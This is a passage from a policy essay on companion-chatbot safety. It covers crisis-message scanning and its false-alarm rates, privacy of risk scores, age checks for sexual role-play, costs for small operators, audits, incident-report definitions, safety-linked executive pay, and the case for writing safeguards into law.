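Money is another limit. Character.AI was spending about $7 million a month on computing, so 90 days of normal service would have cost about $21 million, which a company in trouble may not have. It could more easily set aside enough to run the export tool, which doesn't need a language model.

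### Privacy and monitoring

A crisis clause works only if software scans users' messages, and even good software will flag many harmless ones. Suppose users send 10 million messages a day and 1,000 of them reveal a real crisis. A classifier that catches 90% of these will find 900. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other messages, it will produce about 50,000 false alarms, or more than 55 for each crisis message it catches.

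Sending every flagged message to an employee would therefore expose tens of thousands of harmless private conversations a day. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports that OpenAI routes some dangerous conversations to human reviewers. A less intrusive approach is to show a helpline automatically after any flag and involve a person only when the user asks or several signs point to immediate danger.

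The results of monitoring are sensitive too, because they can show which users seem most troubled. Bot Mutiny reports that the attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's risk scores. A company can reduce this risk by deleting scores quickly and keeping only anonymous totals for its reports. But auditors need some conversations to check those totals, and California requires companies to keep certain crisis records for three years. The best compromise is probably a small, encrypted set of records that only the safety team and the auditor can open.

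### Adult choice and strict defaults

A strict default protects people who never look at the settings, but it can also restrict adults who know what they want. How much it restricts them depends mostly on how hard the default is to change. Turning on erotic role-play with one tap is a small burden, but having to hand over an identity document is a much larger one, especially when the app also stores the person's sexual fantasies.

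In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues on behalf of a technology policy think tank that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective approaches borrowed from social media. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. This is a reasonable case against checking everyone's age before any conversation. The case is weaker against checking ages for sexual role-play, because minors have reported receiving it and a company that doesn't check ages can't reliably keep them out. A company could limit checks to that feature and accept a method that reveals only that the user is an adult.

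Some protections should have no off switch. An adult may choose a cruel character, but nobody benefits from being unable to end the scene.

### What a small operator can afford

*Regulating AI “Companion Chatbots”*, from the newsletter creativitymachine, points out that California's SB 243 has no minimum revenue or number of users and covers companies that rent their model from someone else. A company policy that makes no allowance for size could be just as demanding.

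The cost depends on the safeguard. If a simulated conversation costs 5 cents, 30,000 stop-command tests cost $1,500. If a person then spends a minute checking each one, the company needs 500 hours of work, so it should use software for most of the checking and have people review a sample. A company with five employees could not afford a full-time clinician, but several operators could share one. They could also share test conversations, and model developers could publish their test results so that operators would not need to repeat the tests.

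A small operator could reasonably have longer deadlines and less frequent audits, but it should still have a stop command, a crisis response and a person who answers complaints.

### Audits, incident reports and pay

An audit is useful only if the auditor can find problems the company would rather not publish. The auditor should choose the test conversations, see a sample of real failures and report to the board instead of the product team. The company will usually pay for the audit, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Changing auditors every few years and publishing their methods would help. So would letting outsiders test the product without permission, as Common Sense Media did with ChatGPT for Teens.

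Incident reports need fixed definitions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises companies preparing for California's reporting rules to agree on what counts as a "referral" and to keep an audit trail. If a user sees a helpline three times in an evening, one company might count three referrals and another only one. Reports should also give rates. If a company has 300 incidents in 30 million conversations one quarter and 450 in 90 million the next, its rate falls from 10 per million to 5, even though the total rises by half. The rate can still mislead, because a company that gets better at detecting incidents will look worse for a while even if it has become safer.

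Executive pay could give managers a personal reason to care about these numbers. If 20% of a chief executive's $1 million bonus depends on safety, missing the targets would cost the executive $200,000. That may have little effect when the other $800,000 depends on growth and time spent in the app. A stronger rule would cancel the whole growth bonus after a serious breach that the company knew about and failed to fix. Pay should depend on audited failure rates and response times, never on a low number of complaints, which managers could achieve by hiding the report button. The company should also be able to recover a bonus based on false figures.

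When a company publishes a precise policy, outsiders such as consumer-protection agencies can check whether it keeps its promises. But this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise very little.

A company can usually rewrite its own policy when a safeguard becomes expensive, which is one argument for putting the most important duties into law. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services concluded that AI companies "have not demonstrated sufficient commitment to confirming safety on a voluntary basis". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) similarly calls for codified duties instead of voluntary commitments. A company could make its safeguards harder to weaken by writing them into its contract with users and promising 90 days' notice and a published reason before weakening any of them. But a new owner or a desperate board might still find a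 way out of those commitments, and only a law would bind competitors that never made them.
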